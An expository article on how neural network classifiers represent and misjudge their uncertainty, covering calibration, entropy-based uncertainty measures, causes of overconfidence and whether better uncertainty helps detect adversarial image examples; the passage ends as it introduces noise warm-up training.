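# How neural networks misjudge their own uncertainty, and whether this makes them vulnerable to adversarial examples

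## What would it mean for a network to represent its uncertainty?

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, to one class from a fixed list. It is trained on many labelled examples by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs mostly match the labels. Such classifiers can be very accurate, but they have two well-documented weaknesses. They often attach high confidence to wrong answers, and an attacker can make them fail by altering an input so slightly that a person would still recognise it easily. Since at least 2017, researchers have asked whether these weaknesses are connected, so that a network with a better measure of its own uncertainty would be harder to fool, or would at least give a warning. Testing this idea requires a definition of uncertainty, and researchers use several conflicting ones.

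### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the softmax output is 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox. The network predicts cat, the class with the largest value, and practitioners read that value, 0.67, as the network's confidence.

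Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same output as 2, 1 and 0, so if a network gives every class a low score because none fits, the softmax output cannot show this. Doubling the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence in "cat" to 87% but does not change the decision. Confidence can therefore be badly wrong without any loss of accuracy.

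The reason to call a classifier's outputs probabilities is how it is trained, more than the fact that they are positive and sum to one. Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, averaged over the examples. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that the expected loss is lowest only when the outputs equal the true probabilities of the labels given the input. Among all the inputs to which an ideal network gave a 67% probability of "cat", 67% would therefore be cats. Real networks learn from finite data and often fall well short of this ideal.

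### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, for every p between 0 and 1, the classifier should be right on a fraction p of the inputs to which it assigns confidence p.

No finite test set can check this for every p, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

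ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a tester sorts 100 predictions into two bins by confidence. The upper bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, and 48 of them (80%) are right. The lower bin holds 40 with an average confidence of 70%, and 30 of them (75%) are right. The network is overconfident in the upper bin by 15 percentage points and slightly underconfident in the lower one, by 5, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. If the tester had put all 100 predictions into one bin, the average confidence would have been 85%, the accuracy 78% and the ECE only 7 points, because the two errors partly cancel. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this sensitivity to binning among the measure's known defects.

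A more serious limitation for the question of attacks is that calibration is an average over a population of inputs. A network that gives 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog" for every picture in an evenly mixed collection has an ECE of zero but is useless. A network can also be well calibrated on data like its training data and, as Gillis and Trappenberg warn, still be confidently wrong when the data change. An attacker picks inputs one at a time and has no reason to pick typical ones, so a low ECE on ordinary photographs gives little assurance about altered ones.

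### Ambiguity and ignorance

A 50/50 output can arise in two ways. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten digit that can be read as a 1 or a 7. More training examples do not help, and the best possible prediction remains undecided. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right, usually because the training data contain little that resembles the input. Epistemic uncertainty should be high for out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind that the training data did not contain.

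The usual way to separate the two is to compare the predictions of several models. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, describe the two quantities involved, predictive entropy and mutual information. The entropy of a prediction is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the classes. It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes share it equally. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the models' individual predictions, and it measures how much the models disagree. The calculation below uses two classes, cat and dog.

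| Probability of "cat" | Averaged prediction | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of single models | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model: 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half the models: 100%; half: 0% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Half the models: 90%; half: 10% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Every model: 99% | 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

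Predictive entropy is the same whether every model gives 50/50 or half give 100% and half give 0%. In the first case, every model represents the picture as ambiguous, and learning its true label would not favour any of them. In the second, each model is fully confident and half of them must be wrong, so learning the label would provide one bit of information by showing which half.

A single network's output cannot distinguish the two situations. Smith and Gal note that with only one model, mutual information is always zero, because the average entropy of the models is the predictive entropy. If the network reproduces the averaged prediction, it outputs 50/50 in both situations. If it is one of the divided set, it might output 100%, with no sign that an equally well-trained network would have output 0%.

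Smith and Gal also point out that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy. If an attacker pushes the averaged prediction to 99% for the wrong class, mutual information can be at most 0.08 bits, whatever the individual models predict.

Several methods produce the multiple predictions that these measures need. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over the weights, updates it on the training data to get a posterior, and averages the predictions of many weight settings drawn from that posterior. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a deep network. The reference method for approximating it is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weight settings by simulating the motion of a particle through the space of weights, but it takes a lot of computation and scales poorly to large datasets. Monte Carlo dropout needs much less computation. It runs the same input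 through one trained network several times, switching off random units each time, and compares the results. The altered networks all stay close to a single solution, so the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random weights. These networks tend to reach distinct solutions, which is the usual explanation for why ensembles do better than dropout in the benchmarks that Gillis and Trappenberg review.

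### Does the two-way division hold?

Many researchers doubt that it does, for reasons that differ a good deal in their consequences.

The mildest objection is that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs (2025)* points out that the uncertainty would be epistemic for someone who could use the coin's full physical state to predict the result better than chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI (2026)* makes the same point about noise that a richer model could resolve into structure. Gillis and Trappenberg accept this and treat the split as a modelling convention. Accepting it makes little difference here, since one can fix the type of network and the form of the input before asking the question.

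The choice of mutual information as the measure is harder to defend. In the earlier example, half the models give 100% and half give 0%. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents (2025)* uses a case of this kind. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement, it is at its maximum there, but if it means the number of models that remain possible, it is close to its minimum, because only two are left. Now suppose that nothing is known about the probability of "cat", so that every value from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Predictive entropy is 1 bit and the average entropy of the models is 0.72 bits, which leaves a mutual information of 0.28 bits. Complete ignorance therefore scores far lower than a choice between two opposite certainties, which scores 1 bit. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms (2026)*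 lists this as one of several ways in which mutual information lacks the properties one would want from a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and it instead adopts a measure based on the variance of the predicted probabilities.

A third criticism concerns epistemic uncertainty, which textbooks describe as the part of uncertainty that more data can remove. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that researchers have used each of these two terms for several distinct quantities. It also shows that, with finite data, mutual information only estimates the removable part, sometimes very badly. The paper proposes starting from the decision to be made and defining uncertainty as the loss one expects from the action that looks best on one's current beliefs. Under this definition, one choice of loss gives entropy and another gives variance.

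*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) supports this complaint with a proof. In its example, someone tosses a fair coin once and hides the result, which fixes the label of every type B input. The training data contain only type A inputs, whose labels are separate random coin flips. The label of a type B input then has one bit of uncertainty, all of it mutual information between the label and the hidden coin, because anyone who saw the coin would know the label. More type A examples would not reduce this uncertainty, but one labelled type B example would remove it. The standard measure therefore classes it as epistemic and the standard definition does not, so no classification can satisfy both. Young proposes three kinds of uncertainty instead of two: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same sort would remove, and epistemic uncertainty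 that only data from a different source would remove.

Young argues that working systems do apply the textbook definition literally, for instance when they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same kind of data. This answers the possible objection that nobody takes the definition so literally and that "more data" always meant "some suitable data". The construction proves that the third kind of uncertainty exists, but it cannot show how common it is. If adversarial inputs lie in regions that natural data never reach, as one hypothesis holds, the uncertainty about them would plausibly be of this kind, and collecting more ordinary photographs would not remove it.

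In Young's noisy version of the coin problem, the correct mutual information is 0.53 bits, the figure in the table for models divided between 90% and 10%. An ensemble of eight small networks showed about 0.33 bits of disagreement early in training but about 0.0005 bits at the end, because every network had converged on the same hedged 50/50 answer. This convergence requires a training objective that determines the best answer at the queried point. For linear models with more weights than data, where the objective does not determine the answer, Young shows that the disagreement is randomness left over from the starting weights, and its size depends on the scale the engineer chose for them. Practical ensembles fall between these extremes, so the proofs justify caution about ensemble disagreement but do not show that it is worthless.

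The arithmetic limits how high mutual information can be in a small ensemble. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of two models and two classes. If one model gives 100% to "cat" and the other gives 90%, predictive entropy is 0.29 bits, average entropy is 0.23 bits and mutual information is about 0.05 bits. No other pair of models with the same averaged prediction could have higher mutual information. When both models are confident, mutual information therefore has to be smaller than average entropy, the aleatoric term, regardless of the training data. The constraint weakens as models join the ensemble. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers of 4 to 41 million weights, both terms shrank as the networks grew, and mutual information fell to roughly 20% of the total. The larger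 networks were still better at picking out unfamiliar classes, so small values of mutual information can still rank inputs usefully.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) keeps the old terms and derives the entropy-based pair from a general decomposition of expected loss, which makes the pair one legitimate choice among many. In the experimental literature, it is probably safest to read predictive entropy as a measure of how spread out the averaged prediction is and mutual information as a measure of how much a particular set of models disagrees, and to require a separate argument each time for whether that disagreement reflects missing knowledge.

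### Attacks and defences

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stress that the change is worst-case rather than random, and that the model gives the wrong answer with high confidence. A typical attack computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, then shifts every pixel in the direction that increases it, in one step or many smaller ones. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Under the most common rule, no pixel may change by more than ε, so on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets every pixel shift by up to about 3% of the range.

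Attackers also differ in what they know. *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification (2020)* adopts a white-box setting, in which the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters. An adaptive attack also takes the defence into account. If the defender rejects every input with high mutual information, an adaptive attacker looks for a change to the input that flips the predicted class while keeping mutual information low. An attacker who has every weight of the classifier but ignores the rejection rule is white-box but not adaptive, and surviving only this kind of attack is weak evidence that a defence works.

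Adversarial training is the most direct defence. The engineer generates adversarial examples and trains the network on them with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to lower a network's error on handwritten digits. How it affects confidence is a separate question from how it affects accuracy.

Selective classification withholds a network's answer when its uncertainty is high, without changing the network itself. This reduces coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer, and aims to reduce the error rate among those answered. How far the error rate falls depends on the quality of the uncertainty score. In the calibration example above, answering only the sixty most confident cases would cut the error rate from 22% to just 20%. To measure how well a score detects attacks, researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a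 higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen normal one. The AUROC is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one.

### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they lack a proper representation of their uncertainty, and that supplying one would remove most or all of the vulnerability. Smith and Gal come close to this position. They take their experiments as evidence that adversarial examples are an artefact of how people train networks, and they expect models to become harder to fool as a side effect of handling uncertainty properly. They also concede that white-box attacks on their dropout networks still succeeded with changes too small to see, which they attribute to dropout being a crude approximation. They may be right, but the strong form is then hard to refute, because a defender can blame any failure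 on the approximation.

The weak form claims only that a good measure of uncertainty would be unusually high on the altered input and so reveal the attack, even if the network still gives the wrong answer. Smith and Gal reason that adversarial images lie away from natural images, in regions where the training data hardly constrain the model, and that models should disagree there. The weak form could be true even if the strong form is false, because a measure of uncertainty could detect attacks even if the lack of one isn't what makes the network vulnerable to them.

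Part of the disagreement over the strong form comes from differing definitions of an adversarial example. Gal and Smith count a slightly altered input as adversarial only if the network gives high probability, say above 90%, both to its answer on the original and to a different answer on the altered version. Better uncertainty then removes adversarial examples almost by definition, because an altered input no longer counts if the network gives the wrong class only 55%. The broader definition counts any induced error, including this one. A result that supports the strong form under the narrow definition may therefore be no evidence for it under the broader one.

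Both forms had early opponents. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples primarily to networks' largely linear response to their inputs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to networks' uncertainty about their predictions rather than to a failure to represent that uncertainty, which is nearly the reverse of the strong form. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) raised a difficulty for the weak form. It studied a Gaussian process classifier, a smoother stand-in for a Bayesian neural network, and found that the classifier's output could be wrong while its confidence and uncertainty both looked normal.

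## Why are standard networks overconfident?

Both forms of the claim assume that ordinary training makes networks too confident. Some of this overconfidence comes from the loss function and appears even on ordinary inputs. Some comes from the functions that many networks compute, whose outputs grow more extreme the further an input lies from the training data. The output of a network with a single set of weights also doesn't indicate when other weights that fit the training data equally well would have given a different answer. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place.

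### The training loss

Suppose a network has two classes, cat and dog, and a training photograph carries the label "cat". The cross-entropy loss on this photograph depends only on the gap between the logit for "cat" and the logit for "dog":

loss = ln(1 + e^(−gap))

The network classifies the photograph correctly once the gap is above zero, but the loss keeps falling as the gap grows well past that point. The last column below gives the loss for the same logits if the label were "dog".

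| Logit gap | Confidence in "cat" | Loss if the label is "cat" | Loss if the label is "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 5.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 10.000 |

Widening the gap between the logits always lowers the loss on a correct label, so training keeps pushing them apart. The push weakens as the gap grows, because the slope of the loss equals one minus the confidence. This slope is 12% at a gap of 2 and less than 0.005% at a gap of 10. Once the network classifies every training photograph correctly, enlarging the weights of the last layer is a simple way to widen all the gaps together without changing any decision.

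The expected loss is lowest when a network's outputs equal the true probabilities, but this result concerns an average over all the labels an input might receive, and most training sets have only one label per input. If six people in ten would call a blurred photograph a cat, and the training set included all ten labels, the average loss would be lowest at 60% confidence (a gap of 0.41). Some researchers do train on such label distributions. With the single label "cat", the loss is lowest at 100% confidence, and a network with enough weights to fit each photograph separately can get very close to that.

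Wide gaps raise the average loss on new photographs. Suppose the network is right on 90% of them and produces the same gap every time. Its average loss is 0.33 at a gap of 2, 0.51 at a gap of 5 and 1.00 at a gap of 10. A gap of 2.2 would match the 90% accuracy, but the loss on correctly classified training photographs keeps falling as the gap widens, so minimizing that loss doesn't keep the gap at 2.2.

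Guo and colleagues observed this pattern in a 110-layer residual network trained to classify small colour photographs into 100 classes (the CIFAR-100 dataset). Partway through training, the loss on test photographs began to rise again, while the share of wrong answers kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Overfitting had made the network's probabilities worse without making its answers less accurate.

This result was surprising in 2017 because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found in 2005 that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues compared the residual network with LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, and measured an expected calibration error of 16.53% for the newer network against 4.85% for the older one. Calibration got worse when they made networks deeper or wider, added batch normalisation (which stabilises the signals inside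 a network during training), or reduced weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The effect of weight decay fits the account above, because the penalty directly counteracts the growth of the logits. Calibration kept improving with more weight decay well past the point of best accuracy, so tuning only for accuracy gives too little weight decay for the best calibration. Guo and colleagues varied one factor at a time on a few networks, and they do not claim to have established causes.

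The same paper made temperature scaling the standard fix. After training, the engineer divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. They pick the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples held back from training, and don't change the weights. In the three-class example of the previous section, a temperature of 2 turns the logits 4, 2 and 0 into 2, 1 and 0. Confidence in "cat" falls from 87% to 67%, but "cat" remains the answer.

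| Network and data | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| 110-layer residual network, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| 110-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| 152-layer residual network, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Document classifier, 20 News | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Document classifier, Reuters | 0.85% | 0.91% |

More flexible corrections did no better on images. When each class had its own factor, the fitted factors were nearly equal. Fitting a full matrix to the logits overfitted the held-back examples and raised the residual network's calibration error on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%. Most of the miscalibration therefore came from logits that were too large by about the same factor, which is roughly what one would expect if the loss had inflated them all.

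Temperature scaling corrects the network's average confidence on data like the held-back examples, but because it uses a single number, it cannot raise confidence on some inputs while lowering it on others. It also never changes which logit is largest, so the network will still misclassify any altered photograph that it misclassified before scaling.

By 2021 the trend towards worse calibration had weakened. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Vision transformers, which use an architecture first designed for language, were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, and so was MLP-Mixer. Neither design uses convolutions, the small filters that most earlier image classifiers slid across the picture. Their advantage in calibration persisted after temperature scaling,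 so they differed from the older families in more than the overall scale of their outputs.

Neither network size nor the amount of training data explains much of the difference. Within most families, larger networks still made fewer mistakes but had somewhat higher calibration error on ordinary test photographs, as in 2017. Changing the size of a residual network could not give it a vision transformer's combination of accuracy and calibration. When one residual network was first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, its calibration error after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively. Longer training made networks more accurate and less well calibrated, which again fits the account based on the loss. Minderer and colleagues speculate that the architecture itself plays a large part.

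They also tested the networks on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of ImageNet photographs with blur, pixelation and other corruptions. Calibration generally deteriorated as the corruption got worse, but more slowly in vision transformers and MLP-Mixer than in the other families. On these corrupted images, larger networks were better calibrated than smaller ones. So although the loss always pushes networks toward overconfidence, a large, accurate image classifier need not be badly overconfident on photographs, even somewhat damaged ones.

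### Calibration and the curvature of the loss

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and repeatedly measured two quantities during training: its calibration error and the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move away from their current values. Both started small, rose, peaked at about the same time and then fell. On the training images, their correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.92 across five optimisers (the rules that use the slope of the loss to update the weights).

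The explanation uses the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the other logits. With two classes this is the gap in the table above. Let Q be the average of e^(−margin) over the training examples and K the number of classes. Morosini and colleagues prove that once the network classifies every training example correctly,

Q / K ≤ ECE ≤ (K − 1) × Q

and that Q also sets an upper limit on the curvature, provided that small changes of the weights cannot move the logits too much. With two classes and a margin of 2 on every example, Q is 0.135, and the formula places the calibration error between 0.068 and 0.135. The actual value is 0.119, the difference between 100% accuracy and 88.1% confidence. As the margins grow, the calibration error and the limit on the curvature shrink together.

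The calibration error in this theorem is underconfidence. If the network gets every training example right, perfect calibration on those examples means 100% confidence on all of them, and growing margins bring the network closer to that. The same growth makes the network overconfident on new images, where some of its answers are wrong. The clearest case in these experiments was the optimiser Muon, which drove the training margins unusually high and the training calibration error almost to zero, while the calibration error on test images stayed high. On test images, the correlation between curvature and calibration was 0.96 to 0.98 for three of the optimisers, but only 0.15 for the popular optimiser AdamW and slightly negative for Muon.

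For data that the network does not classify perfectly, the paper proves only a weak upper bound. The bound replaces the margin with the smallest margin within a small distance of the input. If one example in a thousand has a margin of −10, Q is at least 22, which is uninformative as a bound on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The paper does not claim that its bounds are tight.

It is also unclear whether curvature causes the miscalibration. SAM, an optimiser that seeks out flat regions of the loss, kept the curvature low, but calibration error on the training images still peaked about as high as with ordinary training. Muon and a method that removes the steepest directions from each step both lowered that peak without keeping the loss flat. Morosini and colleagues conclude that the path an optimiser takes during training matters more than how flat the loss is where it ends up. Their test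 results complicate this conclusion, because in a later experiment with a 20-layer residual network and the ordinary loss, SAM had a calibration error of 2.0% on test images, against 6.1% to 8.1% for the other three optimisers.

That experiment tested a new training objective, which adds two penalties to the cross-entropy, one on the difference between the predictions for an image and for an adversarially altered copy, and one on how fast the margin changes with the input. The objective lowered the calibration error on test images from 6.5% to 1.9% with Muon, from 8.1% to 5.6% with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and from 2.0% to 1.7% with SAM, without reducing accuracy. This is modest evidence that calibration and robustness are related, since both improve when small changes to the input do not reduce the margin much. However, the adversarial penalty did not always help. With stochastic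 gradient descent, the second penalty alone gave a slightly lower error than the two together. The experiment used only small image classifiers and left language models to future work.

### Confidence far from the training data

The explanation so far covers inputs that resemble the training data, but for inputs far from that data, confidence depends mainly on the shape of the function the network computes. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any input to the network, some units are on, meaning their output is positive, and the rest are off. As long as the same units stay on, each layer only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds constants, so each logit is a linear function of the network's input plus a constant. The slopes of these functions change when a unit switches on or off. The input space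 therefore divides into a finite number of regions with flat sides, each with its own set of slopes and constants.

In region r, the logits are V_r x + a_r, where the matrix V_r has one row of slopes for each class and a_r is a list of constants. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that if no V_r contains two identical rows, then for almost every input x, the softmax probability of some class at the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α goes to infinity. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number can therefore bring the network's confidence as close to 100% as desired.

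The proof first follows the ray of points αx as α grows. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it, so the ray cannot return to a region after leaving it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one. Inside this last region, each logit is a straight-line function of α. The logit with the largest slope therefore exceeds the others by gaps that grow linearly with α, and softmax gives its class a probability that approaches 1.

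Suppose the logits along a ray are 0.2α + 1 for "cat", 0.5α − 1 for "dog" and 0.1α for "fox", and the ray is already in its last region at α = 1. The network predicts "cat" with 66% confidence at α = 1, "dog" with 71% at α = 10, and "dog" with 99.9% at α = 30. By then the constants, which favoured "cat", no longer matter. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the training data contained anything similar to the input.

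The assumption that no two rows are identical rules out a tie. If "cat" and "dog" had the same slopes in the last region, their scores would rise together and they could share the probability forever. Hein and colleagues find this hard to imagine in a normally trained network. The phrase "almost every" excludes the rare directions in which two different rows give equal slopes. The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks with the usual types of pooling. It also covers leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of each negative input. Temperature scaling divides the growing gaps by a constant, which delays the effect but cannot prevent it.

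The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values lie in a fixed range and an image therefore cannot be scaled indefinitely. In practice, this limit offers little protection against overconfidence. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, more than 98% of the images still received over 95% confidence.

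An earlier experiment had found the same weakness. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced "fooling images", which mean nothing to a person but which a network assigns to a familiar class with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm that starts with random images, repeatedly picks one and changes it at random, and keeps the new version if the network gives it more confidence for some class than any image before it. In one version of the experiment, the algorithm changed individual pixels and produced images that looked like television static. In another, it changed a small program that draws the image and produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition.

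Both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations on a LeNet trained on handwritten digits. AlexNet, a much larger network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had images that reached at least 99% confidence. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence on natural photographs.

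Many of the patterns contain features of the class the network assigns them to. The image AlexNet labels a baseball has red stitching on a white background, and the one it labels a remote control has a grid of buttons. Such features are enough to tell a baseball from the other 999 classes, and training never required the network to check for anything else. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from an image, the network's confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had been raising it. This is consistent with treating a logit as a sum that keeps rising as evidence accumulates, even when no real object could look like the image.

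Some fooling images got at least 99.99% confidence from two networks with different starting weights, or even different architectures. An ensemble of those two networks would show almost no disagreement on such an image. Other images fooled only the network they were evolved to fool, and disagreement between the networks would have exposed those. Digit networks retrained with the fooling images as a separate class recognised the old images, but the algorithm soon found new ones that fooled them, even after many rounds of retraining.

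A classifier doesn't have to be highly confident on strange inputs. Hein and colleagues also considered radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms that shrink with the distance between the input and each training example. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero, so softmax gives the classes nearly equal probabilities. They proved this and gave an explicit distance beyond which it holds. They regarded finding a comparable guarantee for a class of ordinary neural networks as an important open problem.

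As a partial remedy for images, they trained networks to give equal probabilities to random noise, which made up half of each training batch. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on such noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the minimum for ten classes. But when they searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point with the highest confidence, confidence at those points still averaged 98.5%. Including this search in training taught the network to be unsure throughout the neighbourhood, and the average dropped to 11.2%. The error rate on ordinary photographs hardly changed. Even these networks reached 99.9% confidence when the noise was brightened enough, by a median factor of 45.3 for CIFAR-10, as the theorem implies.

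This training also lowered average confidence on CIFAR-10 adversarial examples from 100% to 63.3%, although the networks had never seen such examples in training. Even so, confidence was hardly better than chance at telling the altered images from normal ones, with an AUROC of 51.2%. The AUROC was 77.8% for photographs of house numbers and 26.7% for CIFAR-100, where the altered images usually received more confidence than the normal ones. The attack was fairly strong, with a perturbation budget of a tenth of the brightness range, but low confidence on noise evidently does not carry over reliably to inputs close to real photographs. The theorem covers only inputs far from them.

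### A single set of weights

A ReLU network's linear extrapolations would do less harm if its confidence reflected the uncertainty in their slopes. Training determines these slopes well only in regions where there are data. Many settings of the weights fit the training set about equally well but can give different predictions far from it. Standard training keeps only one setting, so the network's confidence doesn't reflect these differences.

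Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, worked out what happens if one keeps the other settings and averages their predictions. They treat the weights as following a normal distribution around the trained values. With two classes, a single logit decides the prediction. The probability of the first class is the sigmoid of this logit, 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), which is what softmax reduces to in this case. If the logit is itself uncertain, with a certain mean and variance, a well-known approximation gives

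averaged prediction ≈ sigmoid( mean / √(1 + π × variance / 8) )

Uncertainty about the logit moves the predicted probability towards 50%. Suppose the network extracts one feature, the input's distance a from the training data, and multiplies it by a weight with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The logit then has mean 2a and standard deviation 2a.

| Distance a | Mean logit | Sigmoid of the mean | Averaged prediction |
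|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 82.9% |
| 10 | 20 | above 99.9999% | 83.1% |

At a great distance, the network that keeps only the mean weight becomes certain, while the averaged prediction levels off at about 83% because the standard deviation grows as fast as the mean and the two cancel. The same limit can be estimated without the formula. Nearly every individual weight gives a prediction close to 0% or 100% at that distance, so the average is the share of weights that are positive. For a normal distribution whose mean is one standard deviation above zero, this share is 84%, so the formula is off by about a percentage point. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty, about 0.63 bits, is the mutual information described in the previous section, and it is missing from the single network's prediction.

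Kristiadi and colleagues prove a general version for ReLU networks with two classes. If only the weights of the last layer are uncertain, the confidence far from the data cannot exceed

sigmoid( ‖μ‖ / √(π × λ / 8) )

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of average weights and λ is the variance of the weights in the direction in which it is smallest. With one weight of mean 2 and variance 4, this is the 83% of the example. A similar bound holds if all the weights are uncertain. The bound is always below 100%, but it can be very close to it if the weights have little variance in some direction, so the theorem by itself does not promise that a network will be suitably unsure.

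The paper estimates the variances with the Laplace approximation, which measures the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. It assigns a large variance to directions in which the loss is flat, because moving the weights that way barely worsens the fit. The method needs no retraining. With two classes, it also leaves every decision unchanged, because dividing the mean by a positive number cannot change its sign. If an attacker has pushed an input across the boundary between the classes, it therefore stays on the wrong side, even if the confidence changes.

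The experiments compared an ordinary network, the same network after temperature scaling, and the same network with a Laplace approximation applied only to its last layer. The test inputs were images of random noise with pixel values multiplied by 100. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, average confidence was 98.9% for the ordinary network, 97.6% after temperature scaling and 50.6% with the Laplace approximation. Results on house numbers and CIFAR-100 were similar.

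A drawback is that average confidence also fell on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4% on the two-class CIFAR-10 task and from 99.9% to 79.4% on handwritten digits, even though the answers did not change. Part of the reason is how the researchers set the amount the weights could vary before any training data came in. They chose a value that gave high probability to correct labels on ordinary images and high entropy on images of random noise, so the low confidence on scaled-up noise is partly a result of tuning on noise.

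There is no theorem for more than two classes, and the results were less uniform. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered confidence to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and 5.9% for CIFAR-100, but confidence stayed at 99.9% for handwritten digits. An approximation that covers all layers, which needs more computation, lowered confidence on the digits task to 55.6%. On real but unfamiliar pictures, the last-layer method mostly made the network less confident about everything and hardly changed the ranking of inputs. When a CIFAR-10 network received photographs of house numbers, the method lowered average confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC for separating them from CIFAR-10 photographs rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

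### Warming up on random noise

Jeonghwan Cheon and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean research university, look for the cause of overconfidence at the start of training. Their paper, *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026, according to KAIST's announcement, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*. They propose training a network briefly on random noise before it receives any real data. The method is inspired by the developing brain, which produces spontaneous activity before any input arrives from the senses.

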